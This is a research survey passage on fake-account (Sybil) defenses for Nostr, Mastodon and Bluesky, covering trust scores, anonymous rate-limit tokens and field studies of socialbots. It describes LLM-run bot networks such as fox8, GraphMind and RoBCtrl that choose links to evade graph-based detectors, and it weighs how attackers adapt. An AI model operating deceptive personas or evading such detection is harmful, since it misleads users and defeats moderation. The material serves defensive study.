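A relay could show every new account for two weeks, then hide it unless a trusted person had followed it. This would give Farah a fair chance to meet people, but an attacker could replace each fake account when its two weeks ran out. Keeping 1,000 fakes visible all year would take about 26,000 accounts. These would be free on Nostr and would cost $5,200 at Farcaster's proposed price of 20 cents each.

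Friedman and Resnick argue that if newcomers get good treatment first and scrutiny later, a cheat can keep coming back as a newcomer. A probation period, which Prost's design includes, reverses the order by restricting new accounts and relaxing the limits later. The limits shouldn't relax with account age alone, however, since Portal Kombat's accounts already sat silent for a week or more. A reply or follow from an established user would be a better condition for ending probation.

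### People behind shared addresses, VPNs and Tor

Limits based on network addresses also restrict people who share an address. Mobile networks and internet providers often give hundreds or thousands of subscribers the same address because the older address system, IPv4, has only 4.3 billion addresses. Subscribers don't choose this and usually don't know about it.

In October 2025, the internet company Cloudflare published *One IP address, many users*, a study in which Giotsas and Fayed trained software to recognize such addresses. The training data included over 200,000 known examples, 180,000 addresses of VPNs and similar services, and nearly 900,000 addresses that belonged to single subscribers. Cloudflare then compared how much of the traffic from each kind of address seemed to come from bots.

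Cloudflare's customers rate-limited shared IP addresses three times as often as other addresses, probably because a thousand people loading pages through one address can easily exceed a limit meant for one person. Yet bots made up about the same proportion of traffic on a typical shared address as on a typical unshared one, 4.8% against 4.7%. The average was lower for shared addresses, 7% against 13.1%, because some unshared addresses carried only bots.

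The burden is heavier in Africa and much of Asia, where providers share addresses more because North American and European organizations received most of the large address blocks decades ago. African providers also put more people behind each address. Cloudflare counted addresses rather than people, so the difference in how many people were affected is probably larger than the threefold difference it found.

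VPN and Tor users share addresses by choice. A VPN sends a person's traffic through the provider's servers, and Tor sends it through a chain of volunteers' machines so that no single machine has both the person's address and the destination. A website receives only the address of the last machine, called the exit. Tor publishes a list of exits, so a website can easily block them all.

Khattak, Fifield and colleagues, in *Do You See What I See?*, measured the blocking of Tor users in 2015 by connecting to websites through Tor exits and through ordinary machines at the same time. At least 1.3 million addresses that accepted ordinary connections refused those from Tor, and 3.67% of the 1,000 most popular sites blocked Tor users on their home pages. Some sites blocked Tor deliberately, while others used automated defenses that had reacted to someone else's abuse from the same exit, which Khattak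 and colleagues call "fate-sharing". Some of the published blocklists also included every address near an exit.

These figures are old, and they count only sites that blocked Tor users on arrival. They exclude sites that let Tor users read but not register, and registration is the step that matters most to Farah.

### Are Tor users worse contributors?

Sites that block Tor rarely find out what they are losing. Wikipedia offers some evidence because its block was unreliable for years. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (Tran, Hill and colleagues, 2019) compares 11,363 Tor edits that got through to the English edition between 2007 and 2018 with the same number of edits from three other groups, made in the same months.

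| Editors | Article edits that others reverted, through 2013 | Edits that reviewers judged not damaging |
|---|---|---|
| Using Tor | 41% | 70% |
| Not logged in, ordinary address | 30% | 72% |
| Logged in, first edit | 35% | 65% |
| Logged in, with earlier edits | 5.5% | About 93% |

The reviewers in the last column, who didn't know which group an edit came from, found Tor users' edits about as good as other newcomers' and much worse than experienced editors'. Tor users' text also lasted at least as well as other newcomers' text. *A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019), a close reading of Tor users' edits, also found that many were in line with Wikipedia's norms.

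Arguments between editors account for part of the difference in reverts. Tor users were more likely to undo other people's edits, and Wikipedia's editors kept fewer than a third of those reversals. Tran and colleagues found 30 cases in which Tor users broke a rule against repeatedly reverting the same page, compared with 13 in the other three groups combined. A person can get around this rule by switching Tor exits, so some of these users were abusing their anonymity.

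These Tor users had all found a way past the block, perhaps by luck or persistence, so they may not represent everyone it stopped. They also wrote before language models made it cheap to run thousands of plausible accounts. The study is good evidence that many Tor users have something to contribute, but it can't show what share of new Tor accounts on Nostr or Mastodon would be fake today.

### Why a trust score protects Dev but not Farah

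A trust score belongs to an account rather than an IP address. If Dev connects through a VPN, Chloe still follows him and his score doesn't change. A relay could therefore check the score first and apply address limits only to authors with low scores, which would be better than blocking VPNs altogether. Dev could post as usual, even if a spammer had used the same VPN server an hour earlier.

Farah gets no such benefit. If she also connects through a VPN, the relay has no trust score to offset her address's bad reputation, and she has to share that address's small allowance with every other stranger on the same VPN server. On Mastodon or a PDS, she may fail an address check at sign-up, before anyone can follow her.

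Getting vouched for is also harder for people who use Tor to keep their identity secret. Suppose Farah wants an account that her employer can't connect to her. Hillebrand points out that the public follow lists used to compute Nostr's trust scores also reveal who knows whom. If Farah's closest friends are the first to follow her account, their follows reveal that it's hers. She would have to win the trust of strangers, but they can't see her account because its trust score is too low.

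### Limits that don't identify anyone

Cryptography can replace address limits with permits that reveal neither a name nor a location. Privacy Pass, a standard for anonymous tokens, works much like Friedman and Resnick's envelope. Farah's app generates random numbers and disguises them. After she passes a test such as a CAPTCHA, an issuer signs the disguised numbers. Her app then removes the disguise, leaving validly signed tokens that the issuer has never seen.

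She then sends one token with each post. The relay checks the signature and confirms that nobody has used that token before. Even if the relay and the issuer compared records, they couldn't tell from the token who had passed the test. If passing a test earns 20 tokens, Farah can make 20 posts from any address, and the thousand people who share her address can each earn 20 of their own.

Rate-limiting nullifiers allow a steady rate of posts instead of a fixed number. Farah joins a group and gets a secret number. Each post carries a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the relay verify that she belongs to the group without revealing which member she is. The post also carries one point on a straight line. The line changes every period, say every minute, but always crosses the vertical axis at her secret number.

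Anyone who sees one point can't tell where the line goes. Two points determine it. Suppose Farah's secret is 7 and this minute's line is

y = 7 + 3*x*

where each post's text determines its *x*. If one post has an *x* of 2, its point is (2, 13). If she breaks the limit with another post in the same minute and its *x* is 5, that point is (5, 22). Anyone can now calculate the slope, (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3, and then her secret, 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. The group can use it to expel her and take any deposit she paid. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that prevents guessing. Each post also carries a tag, the nullifier, that is the same for all of one member's posts in a given minute, so relays know which points to compare.

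The penalty is automatic, so an honest person can trigger it by accident. If Farah's phone and laptop both post in the same minute without coordinating, this reveals her secret.

Both methods need relays to share information. If the 30 relays that receive Farah's post keep separate records, a spammer could spend the same token once at each. To prevent this, the relays would have to share a list of spent tokens or accept only tokens issued specifically for them. With nullifiers, relays have to exchange the points they receive, or a member could send a different post to each relay and never get caught.

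They also need someone to decide who gets tokens or joins the group, because the limit applies to each membership rather than each person. An issuer can give tokens to anyone who solves a CAPTCHA, but agents or paid solvers may pass too. A group can require a deposit, which has the same drawbacks as a fee, or proof that each member is a different person. It could also admit people by trust score, but then Farah couldn't join.

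Anonymous tokens could let Farah's friends bring her in without exposing her, which public follows can't do. A relay could give each established member five blind-signed invitations to pass on. If Ben sent one to Farah and she used it, the relay would know that some member had invited her but not which one. But if Ben sent his other four to fake accounts, the relay couldn't trace them back to him, so an administrator couldn't identify and remove the accounts he had invited as a group.

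## How easily do fake accounts win real followers?

Farah and X1 both need a follow from someone Ana's trust reaches. A trust graph protects Ana only if that follow is hard for X1 to get. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan give the usual reason for expecting this, which is that anyone can send a friend request but the recipient decides whether to accept it. Researchers have measured acceptance rates several times. The best measurements are more than ten years old, and the rates were higher than the designers of trust-graph defenses had assumed.

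### Friend requests on Facebook

*The Socialbot Network* (Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, 2011) describes an eight-week experiment with 102 automated Facebook accounts. The accounts sent friend requests to 5,053 people chosen at random, and 976 (19.3%) accepted. Accounts with female profiles had a higher acceptance rate than those with male profiles (22.3% against 15.9%). People who already had many friends were more likely to accept.

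The fake accounts then sent requests to friends of the people who had accepted, so each new recipient shared at least one friend with the fake. According to The Register (2011), 2,079 of these 3,517 people accepted, or 59%. (The paper gives 1,921, but only the higher number fits its total of 3,055 acceptances.) The rate rose to about 80% for people who shared many friends with the fake. Another 331 Facebook users sent requests to the fakes.

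By the end, each fake account had about 30 friends, far more than it would need to get past SybilLimit. Boshmaf and colleagues concluded that a network like Facebook's was not useful for detecting Sybil accounts.

The effect of mutual friends is also a problem for SybilRank's guarantee, which assumes that attack edges fall at random. On Facebook, one attack edge seems to have made others nearby about three times as likely. Part of that increase may be because people with many friends are both easier to reach through a friend and more willing to accept strangers. Either way, attack edges would tend to cluster. If Ana's app shows an account only after two of her contacts follow it, Ben following a fake account by mistake may make Chloe more likely to follow it too.

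### The fakes on Renren

*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied fake accounts that spammers had created on Renren, then China's largest social network. Renren shared its records of about 660,000 fake accounts it had banned. In a hand-checked sample of 1,000 fake accounts and 1,000 real users, people accepted an average of 26% of the fake accounts' friend requests, compared with 79% of the real users'.

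In the detailed analysis, 80% of the fakes had no links to other fakes, somewhat more than the 70% that SybilRank's designers had cited. Even the fakes that linked to one another had far more links to real accounts. The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9,848,881 attack edges, or about 155 attack edges per fake. The links between fakes were probably accidental. Spammers used software that looked for popular accounts to befriend, and it sometimes picked another fake.

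Every group of fakes had more attack edges than internal links, so a search for tight clusters would have found nothing. The records include only fakes that Renren caught, so they can't show whether the fakes it missed behaved the same way.

These fakes still differed from real users in the graph, because their friends were far less likely to know one another. On a standard measure of this, from 0 (no friends know one another) to 1 (all do), real users averaged 0.0386 and fakes 0.0006. Yang and colleagues combined this measure with how often an account sent friend requests and how many people accepted them. The resulting simple rule caught 98.7% of the fakes in the sample and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real users. Renren used a version of the rule to ban about 100,000 accounts in six months.

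Mastodon, Nostr and Bluesky would have trouble copying that rule because following someone there doesn't normally require permission, so there are usually no refusals to count. Software could instead check how many of the people an account follows have followed it back. But neither Ana nor Dev has followed Farah back, so by this measure she looks worse than Renren's average fake account.

### People who follow back almost anyone

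Twitter users could also follow an account without its owner's permission. In *Understanding and Combating Link Farming in the Twitter Social Network*, Ghosh, Viswanath and colleagues (2012) examined 41,352 accounts that had posted links to blacklisted sites and that Twitter later suspended. By August 2009, these spammers had followed more than 15 million accounts, over a quarter of the network. Fewer than one in thirteen of those accounts had followed any of the spammers back.

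That average includes about 100,000 users who followed back far more often. They returned 80% of the spammers' follows on average and supplied 60% of all the follows the spammers received. Most of these users seem to have been real. Three volunteers examined 100 of the accounts that still existed and agreed that 86 belonged to genuine users. The group included bloggers, marketers, the airline JetBlue and Barack Obama's campaign staff. About 71% had more than 1,000 followers, compared with under 0.3% of a random sample. Ghosh and colleagues call these users social capitalists and suggest that they followed people back to build an audience.

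To test this, the researchers opened an account with two posts and no profile details, and used it to follow 500 of the social capitalists. Within three days, 65 of them (13%) had followed back, which lifted the account into the top 9% of Twitter by PageRank. It is unclear why the rate was so far below 80%, though three days is a short time.

The custom of following back still exists on X (formerly Twitter). *#TeamFollowBack* (2024) used decoy accounts there to find 12 communities, from 12 countries, whose members follow one another back. Some of the communities had a clear political agenda. The study's software for recognizing members' accounts showed promise but had trouble finding most of them.

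For Ana, whether she follows a social capitalist matters much more than how careful the average user is. She may well follow one, because they tend to be popular. Suppose Ben is a social capitalist who follows 5,000 accounts, including all 1,001 fakes, which he followed back. The fakes would make up a fifth of the accounts he follows, and personalized PageRank would give them a total of about 1.4% of Ana's trust. That is four times as much as when he followed 20 accounts and X1 was the only fake among them.

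The number of attempts matters too. If all 1,001 fakes follow each of Ana's ten contacts, they make 10,010 attempts. Even if only one in a thousand succeeded, the fakes would have about ten attack edges to Ana's contacts. Real people are unlikely to judge each fake independently, since someone who ignores one obvious fake will probably ignore the next hundred. But a low success rate offers little protection when attackers can make many attempts with almost no effort.

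### What have language models changed?

Before language models, writing quality doesn't seem to have mattered much to how many followers a fake account won. Freitas, Benevenuto and colleagues (2015), in *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter*, ran 120 automated accounts for 30 days. Half of them only reposted other people's tweets. The other half also posted text from a crude program that chose each word according to the words before it, producing lines such as "take me to fernandos and you'll see". The two halves won about the same number of followers.

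The accounts received 4,601 follows from 1,952 users, or about 38 per account, excluding follows from each other. The researchers had checked that their 600 targets were human, but at least 1,352 of the followers were not targets, so some may have been bots.

How active an account was and whom it approached mattered more than its writing. Accounts that approached software developers in general won the most followers, while those that approached a group of developers who already followed one another won the fewest. This is encouraging for trust graphs because it suggests that close communities are harder to enter. It is also consistent with the Facebook result, since mutual friends help only after someone in the community has accepted the fake account.

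However, Twitter was more likely to suspend the accounts that used the crude text. Language models may therefore help fake accounts more by helping them avoid suspension than by making each user more likely to follow them.

#### The fox8 accounts

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) investigated 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. They searched for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing requests and that careless operators had failed to remove. This led them to a group of accounts that promoted the same three websites, mostly about cryptocurrency. They named the group fox8 after one of the sites.

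The fox8 accounts had an average of 74 followers each, of which about 14 were other fox8 accounts. Yang and Menczer did not establish how many of the other 60 were real people. Some may have been accounts from other botnets or people who follow everyone back. If only a tenth were real, each fake account would still have had six attack edges on average.

Software for detecting machine-written text could not reliably separate these accounts from human ones, but their links were more revealing. Unlike the Renren fakes, they followed one another heavily, and nearly all had a similar number of followers within the group, whereas real people's follower counts vary widely. A trust graph might have caught accounts that a text filter missed. But the researchers found these accounts only because their operators made a careless mistake, and better-run groups may look different.

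#### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies of AI accounts mostly count likes and replies, and several of the accounts were openly automated. *@GrokSet* (2026) found that posts by Grok, the chatbot built into X, received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than human posts in the same conversations. On the Chinese network Weibo, an official bot comments on people's posts. INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025) reports that other users engaged more with posts that had a bot comment, but that the bot didn't lead people to post more overall.

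In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users symbolic awards from accounts that appeared to be either human or automated. The awards didn't make recipients more active, and awards presented as a bot's lottery picks could make them less active. Awards did encourage users to communicate directly with one another. Oda and colleagues suggest that people may resist simple manipulation by bots but not necessarily schemes that imitate human conversation.

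One recent experiment counted follows, though not on a live network. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants chose whom to follow over three rounds, and one option was a language-model bot that argued for accurate beliefs. About 70% followed it at least once, and more than half of those kept following it throughout. This suggests that people will readily follow an AI account they find useful. But participants had to choose from a small group, whereas users of a live network can ignore a stranger without choosing anyone instead.

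Simulations can't settle how easily fake accounts win real followers. Ng, Carley and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, generated an artificial network of bots with invented personalities and compared it with data on real bots and people. The comparison helps show how realistic the bots are, but no real person decided whether to follow them.

The evidence from Bluesky and Mastodon is mostly anecdotal. In *A polite disagreement bot ring is flooding Bluesky*, Willison described bots that "respectfully disagree" with people's posts, apparently to provoke a reply, and thought they were unlikely to earn followers. Hubert (2026) reported in October seeing more and more accounts that sounded like language models, first on Bluesky and then on the fediverse. They replied to people and feigned interest but had no discernible personality.

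Such bots could gain trust without gaining followers on networks like Freenet, where a reply counts as a positive rating. Even replies that argue with a bot would add to its trust.

### Buying followers and accounts

An operator who can't win followers can buy them. Sellers supply either their own fake accounts or real people's accounts that they control without the owners' knowledge. Fake followers, like the silent accounts on Post-X Society's trap server, make a profile look popular but carry no trust. Follows from real people's accounts are real attack edges, even though the owners didn't choose to make them.

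Someone who buys an established account also gets its followers. For *SybilFence*, Cao and Yang (2013) bought 12 fake Facebook accounts that were at least a year old and had 837 friends between them. Accounts with 50 to 100 friends sold for $2 to $6, or 2 to 12 cents per friend. They estimated that people had accepted more than half of the accounts' friend requests, although each account had many requests pending.

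Cao and Yang checked whether these friends were real by writing to all 174 friends of two of the accounts to explain that the account was fake. Within 48 hours, 16 had removed the connection and six had replied that they had accepted by mistake, so at least some of the friends were real. If only those 16 were real, each real friend cost between about 20 cents and $1.30. The true cost was probably lower, because many real people would have ignored the message.

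The fox8 accounts may also have been bought or stolen, since most were more than seven years old when Yang and Menczer found them and so predated ChatGPT. But the operator could have owned them all along.

Resale should be riskier on Nostr, because whoever holds the secret key controls the account and the protocol has no password to change. A buyer can't be sure that the seller hasn't kept a copy of the key. Theft is also worse, because the rightful owner can't lock the thief out. On Mastodon, an administrator can suspend a stolen account or return it to its owner.

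### Bots that people choose to follow

Some automated accounts attract real followers without deceiving anyone. In *The Architecture of a Social Agent*, @void.comind.network says it is an AI agent on Bluesky running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and names its human administrator. The agent's published code, *a digital person for bluesky*, lists other known bots. One turns posts into pictures with inspirational quotations and responds differently to people who don't follow it, which gives them a reason to follow it that has little to do with trust.

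Even an unpopular AI account can pick up followers quickly. In March 2026, Bluesky introduced Attie, an AI tool that helps people build custom feeds. Within days, 125,000 users had blocked its account and 1,500 had followed it, according to reports collected in beSpacific's *Bluesky’s new AI is being rejected by users*. The number of blocks probably exaggerates the hostility because, as Applied Humanism's *March 30, 2026 Note* (2026) explains, people who subscribe to a shared blocklist automatically block every account on it, often without having heard of the account. A fake persona could do plenty with 1,500 followers, though it would not have the publicity that Bluesky gave Attie.

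Void and Attie don't pretend to be people, so they are not Sybil accounts, but they could still pass trust to fakes. If Chloe follows a bot that automatically follows back everyone who follows it, X1000 can get three steps from Ana just by following the bot. A scoring service could prevent this by ignoring the follows of declared bots while still showing their posts.

### Would people be more careful if a mistake cost them something?

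Ben loses almost nothing by following a fake account. He sees a few dull posts, and if he is a social capitalist, he may gain a follower. His follow harms Ana and others who rely on his judgment. He risks more by inviting a fake account to a relay such as Pyramid, because he has only a few invitations and has to answer for whoever joins through him.

The available evidence on whether people would take more care with invitations is indirect and mixed, though it seems reasonable to expect that they would. The Twitter data suggest that incentives matter, since people who stood to gain from a larger audience returned most of the spammers' follows, while users with few followers rarely did. The Facebook experiment suggests that a hidden loss of privacy doesn't deter people. The operator could see an email address for 72% of the people who accepted a fake account as a friend, up from 2% before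 they accepted, but they may not have realized they were exposing this information when they clicked.

Tuenti had at least 180,000 fake accounts even though people could join only by invitation. Invitations might have kept out more fakes if they had been scarce and members had been held responsible for whom they invited. An operator could test this by comparing how often the same members invite fake accounts with how often they follow them.

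Ghosh and colleagues proposed making follows carry responsibility as well. Their formula, Collusionrank, is a kind of PageRank in reverse. Known spammers start with negative scores, which spread to the accounts that follow them:

C(*u*) = 0.15 × d(*u*) + 0.85 × the sum, over all accounts *v* that *u* follows, of C(*v*) / g(*v*)

Here g(*v*) is the number of followers *v* has, and d(*u*) is −1 divided by the number of known spammers if *u* is a known spammer, and 0 otherwise. If X1 is a known spammer, Ben's score falls because he follows X1, and Chloe's falls slightly if she follows Ben. The service adds this negative score to an ordinary PageRank score.

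In a test on the Twitter data, the researchers treated only 600 of the 41,352 spammers as known. PageRank alone put more than 40% of all the spammers in the top fifth of accounts, but the combined score put 94% of them in the bottom tenth. The combined score worked well because the same people tended to follow both known and unknown spammers.

The test can't show whether Collusionrank would make people more careful, because nobody in the data knew about the penalty. The penalty can also be tiny, since all of a spammer's followers share it. If 1,000 fakes follow X1, Ben would receive only about a thousandth of the penalty that X1 passes on. A user who worries about losing rank may decide not to follow Farah either.

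### The age of the numbers

The main field studies measured somewhat different things, but they give a rough idea of how many links a fake could get.

| Study | Network | Attempts that succeeded | Links from outside the group, per fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boshmaf and colleagues | Facebook, 2011 | 19% with strangers, 59% with friends of friends | 30 |
| Yang and colleagues | Renren, up to 2011 | 26% | 155 in the largest connected group |
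| Ghosh and colleagues | Twitter, 2009 data and a later test | 13% of 500 social capitalists | About 190 from accounts the spammers had followed |
| Freitas and colleagues | Twitter, published 2015 | Not reported | 38 |
| Yang and Menczer | Twitter, 2023 | Not reported | 60, an unknown share of them real people |

Half of the spammers on Twitter had 35 followers or fewer, but a few very successful ones raised the average to 190.

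These numbers are strong evidence that attack edges were not scarce on large commercial networks around 2010, but weaker evidence about today. People may have become more suspicious of strangers since then, while fakes have become more convincing, and nobody has measured which change is larger. Repeating the measurements today would require a reliable list of accounts run by language models. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) reports that no public dataset of such accounts has hand-checked labels, and itself relies on Twitter data from 2017 and 2018.

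There also seems to be no published field experiment on Bluesky or Mastodon that measures how many real people follow undeclared AI accounts. People could follow them more or less readily than Facebook users befriended fake accounts. Following an account on these networks reveals less about the follower than a Facebook friendship did, so people may do it more freely. But a friend request waits for an answer and a new follower doesn't, so people may be less likely to follow back.

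Researchers could learn a lot about this without creating fake accounts. Follows are public on Bluesky, and investigators already have lists of known fakes, including the 223 accounts on Post-X Society's trap server. Each follow is stored in the follower's own account, so it can remain after the fake is banned. Counting the real people who followed those 223 accounts would directly measure attack edges on a decentralized network. The count would probably be a low estimate for AI personas, because the trap server's accounts never posted anything that might have attracted followers.

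## How do trust scores hold up when the attacker adapts to them?

In the larger example graph, the attacker already has a real follower, Ben, who follows X1. This gives the 1,001 fakes a combined 0.36% of the personalized PageRank computed from Ana's account. The attacker can now rearrange the links among the fakes, create more of them, look for better-placed followers, or steal an account that Ana's trust already reaches.

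### Raising a score with extra accounts

Two fakes that follow only each other can lift X1 well above Dev. Liu, Parkes and Seuken (2016) analyzed how much such tricks can raise an attacker's score under several scoring methods in *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils*. Under ordinary PageRank, which has no chosen starting account, every extra fake helps. They proved that under personalized PageRank, helpers beyond the first add nothing to the attacker's own score.

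Hitting time uses the same random walk, but an account's score is the chance that a walk from Ana reaches it at least once before restarting, so repeat visits add nothing. Dev and X1 both score 0.36%, and X1's helper doesn't raise X1's score. A walk that moves from X1 to another fake has already counted in full for X1. The other fakes can't bring in new walks, because a walk can reach them only through X1.

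Where the walks restart also matters. If they restarted at random accounts instead of at Ana, an attacker who created half of all accounts would get half of the restarts and could direct those walks to X1.

Liu and colleagues simulated networks of 500 accounts that had each rated 50 others, and let one account at a time cheat. With one extra fake account, the cheater rose an average of about 70 places out of a possible 300 under personalized PageRank. Under hitting time, extra fake accounts made no difference. In smaller networks where many accounts cheated at once, hitting time was also the best guide to which accounts deserved trust, though other scores did slightly better when very few cheated.

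The experiment used artificial networks and measured the attacker's own rank, but someone flooding Ana's replies cares more about how many fakes she sees. With a personalized PageRank cutoff of 0.01%, she sees at most 36. Hitting time keeps X1 from outranking Dev, but it doesn't lower that limit. The average walk makes about 6.7 visits before restarting, so the equivalent cutoff for hitting time is about 0.067%. First arrivals at fakes can't outnumber visits to them, so the limit is still 36.

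An attacker can also lower other people's scores by withdrawing follows. Liu and colleagues proved that, under hitting time, the victim's score can't fall by more than the attacker's score from Ana's viewpoint multiplied by the victim's score from the attacker's viewpoint. X1's score is 0.36%, so it can lower anyone else's score very little.

### Fakes at the edge of the network

Many graph defenses look for a cluster of accounts with few links to everyone else. Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu argue in *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure* that methods based on conductance seem inherently unable to detect a simple kind of attack that has already appeared online. Prost describes this attack as one at the network's periphery.

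A search for isolated clusters would miss some fake accounts and flag some real families. It looks for groups with low conductance, which is the number of links leaving the group divided by its members' total friend counts. A lone fake whose only friends are real people has a conductance of 1, the highest possible, so it doesn't look like a cluster. Ten real relatives who are all friends with one another, and have only one outside friendship among them, have a conductance of 1/91, or about 0.011. That is lower than the conductance of the whole Facebook sample that Alvisi and colleagues tested.

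Personalized PageRank can't separate these accounts either, even though it doesn't search for clusters. If Dev follows a real newcomer and a fake, both get the same score, 0.0023%. Ana can lower her cutoff to admit the newcomer, but then she depends on the judgment of about 200 friends of friends instead of her ten contacts. Any one of them could let in a fake by mistake.

Schoenebeck and colleagues propose looking for a network's hidden community structure instead. That might help a company that can see the whole graph, but there is still very little structure to examine around a newcomer with one follower.

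### When someone steals a trusted account

If an attacker tricks Ben into following one fake account, the fakes get a twentieth of the trust he passes on. An attacker who steals his account can take all of it by replacing his 20 follows with fakes. The fakes' total trust then rises from 0.36% to 7.2%, and up to 722 of them could pass the 0.01% cutoff instead of 36. The trust scores of the 19 real people who relied on Ben's follow drop to zero.

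Stealing a seed is worse, because a thief who controls Ana's account can send 85% of her trust to fakes. In a personal system, this would ruin only her own view, but it could affect every reader of a relay that takes its scores from her account.

Operators with many seeds (accounts already labeled real or fake) can tolerate some wrong labels. *Structure-based Sybil Detection in Social Networks via Local Rule-based Propagation* (2018) introduced SybilSCAR, which starts from the seeds and repeatedly updates each account's score using its neighbors' scores. In the experiments, it tolerated more wrong labels than SybilRank did.

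An attacker can also win followers progressively closer to the seeds without targeting the seeds themselves. *SybilFrame* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2015) notes that the attacker must know the seeds and that the seeds must stay the same for a while, so it advises operators to change them often. Ana can't follow that advice if her own account is the seed. On Nostr, her follow list is also public, so an attacker can see whom to approach.

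*Sybil Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2024) tested a trained detector against a similar attack. The detector was trained on a network where fake accounts linked to real ones at random, then tested on one where a fifth of the links targeted accounts with known labels or their neighbors. It outperformed the other methods on a Facebook graph, so it retained some ability to detect fakes when the attack was better targeted than the one it had trained on.

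### Can language models imitate a human network?

In earlier simulations, language-model bots wrote fluent posts but formed unconvincing networks, with many bots linked to nobody. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes GraphMind, which trains language models on real chains of Twitter follows so that bots choose links more like people do.

Researchers built a network of 1,000 bots in 50 communities and combined it with 1,000 real Twitter accounts, with 41,375 links in total. Any two bots were an average of 4.77 links apart, close to the 4.7 that an earlier study measured among Facebook users. In previous simulated botnets, fewer than 2% of pairs of bots had a path between them.

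Bu and colleagues then tested ten existing detectors on GraphMind's bots. All had been trained on a different set of Twitter accounts. Several were graph neural networks, which learn to classify an account from its own details and those of linked accounts. The simplest of these classified 61.9% of accounts correctly, compared with 80.5% and 72.7% on two earlier simulated botnets. Guessing would get 50%. But another graph detector did better on GraphMind's bots than on one of the older botnets (76.8% against 70.7%).

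Structure seems to explain much of the drop. When the researchers removed both of GraphMind's additions, the accuracy of one of the stronger detectors rose from 72.4% to 87.5%. The bots ran on small models, and a larger one evaded detection slightly better. But Bu and colleagues report that above about 2,000 bots, the models could no longer take in the whole network and chose worse links.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RoBCTRL*, trained software to decide which links bots should add to confuse graph detectors whose inner workings it couldn't see. The system, RoBCtrl, controlled 200 accounts in each of four sets of real data. The two smaller sets gave very different results:

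| | Cresci-15 | MGTAB |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 5,301 | 10,199 |
| Existing links | 14,220 | 1.7 million |
| Links added | About 2,100 (15%) | About 6,000 (0.35%) |
| Fall in accuracy across six detectors | 29 to 50 percentage points | 0.2 to 7 percentage points |

About 63% of the accounts in Cresci-15 were bots, so labeling every account a bot would have been more accurate than most of the detectors were after the attack. Yang, Zeng and colleagues attribute the attack's small effect on MGTAB to the network's density, because a few thousand links are a small fraction of its 1.7 million. A new server or a young network with few links per person is probably more vulnerable.

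Both studies tested trained classifiers, not the trust scores that Nostr services compute. A classifier can learn from any pattern near an account, including links that the attacker controls. By contrast, personalized PageRank computed from Ana's account does not raise X1's score for following celebrities or belonging to a lifelike community. Bu and colleagues note that such a botnet often remains isolated from the wider graph, in which case all 1,000 bots would score zero for Ana.

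RoBCtrl's attack also had a limit on the number of links but apparently didn't need anyone's consent, whereas an attack edge normally does.

The results do apply to services that add a trained detector to their trust score, or that judge accounts by how natural the network around them looks. They also support Cheng and Friedman's theorem in practice, because software can now imitate the structure of a human network fairly well. A convincing set of mutual friends might persuade Ben to follow X1, but neither study tested this on people.

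### Counting refusals

Cao and Yang designed SybilFence to reduce the value of followers won by approaching everyone. It lowers the weight of an account's links when other people refuse its friend requests:

weight = (friends − *a* × refusals) / friends

An account's weight can't fall below zero, and the operator sets the penalty *a* for each refusal. If X1 has ten friends and 15 refusals and *a* is 2/3, the refusals cancel out all ten friendships and X1's weight is zero. Each link gets the lower of its two accounts' weights, and SybilRank then runs on the weighted graph.

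In a simulation on 10,000 Facebook accounts, 200 fake accounts tried to befriend real users, and another 4,800 were connected to real users mostly through those 200. As the number of attack edges grew from about 500 to 3,000, SybilRank's accuracy fell sharply, while SybilFence's fell only a little.

The simulation normally set the refusal rate for real users' requests at 1%. When 40% of fake accounts' requests were refused, SybilFence performed worse than SybilRank once the rate for real users reached 25%. The Renren sample suggests that 1% is too optimistic, though real users there were still refused far less often than fake accounts.

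An adaptive attacker would send requests only to people who accept almost anyone. Cao and Yang assumed that attackers can't tell who those people are, but public follow lists make them much easier to guess.

Attackers could also use false refusals to penalize real users. SybilFence accepts negative feedback about an account only from users that account has contacted, so a thousand fakes can't penalize Dev if he has never contacted them. Nostr lets users mute accounts that have never contacted them. SybilFence, like Renren's rule, would also have few refusals to work with on a follow network.

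### Adding other evidence about accounts

SybilFrame starts with a rough estimate of whether each account is fake and can also estimate which links are attack edges. It then repeatedly adjusts each account's estimate based on its neighbors' estimates. In simulations, the final results were nearly perfect even when the initial classifier was wrong 30% of the time.

Gao and colleagues also tested it on a Twitter graph of 21.3 million accounts, keeping only mutual follows. They considered an account fake if Twitter had suspended it, which gave them 145,156 fakes. These had 18.4 million attack edges, about 127 each, and half of them had no links to other fakes. An earlier method that used only the graph labeled every account fake.

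SybilFrame based its initial estimates on how often an account followed others back, how often others followed it back, and how many of its contacts were connected to one another. At its stricter setting, it caught 51% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 4.2% of active accounts. Because only 0.7% of the accounts were fake, it flagged roughly eleven other accounts for every fake, or about 800,000 compared with 74,000.

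Some of the 800,000 accounts were probably fakes that Twitter had missed. Of the 100 accounts that SybilFrame ranked as most suspicious, 29 were still active, and 24 of those looked fake when the researchers inspected them. Of the 1,000 most suspicious, 552 were suspended accounts, 35 times as many as SybilRank found. Like SybilRank at Tuenti, SybilFrame is much better suited to selecting accounts for human inspection than to removing them automatically.

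The extra evidence gives attackers something new to imitate. Gao and colleagues argue that fakes would have to link to one another to look natural on all three features, forming a cluster that the second stage could catch. GraphMind's bots would be a good test of this argument because they form communities with human-like clustering, but nobody seems to have run SybilFrame against them. Newcomers like Farah may also look suspicious.

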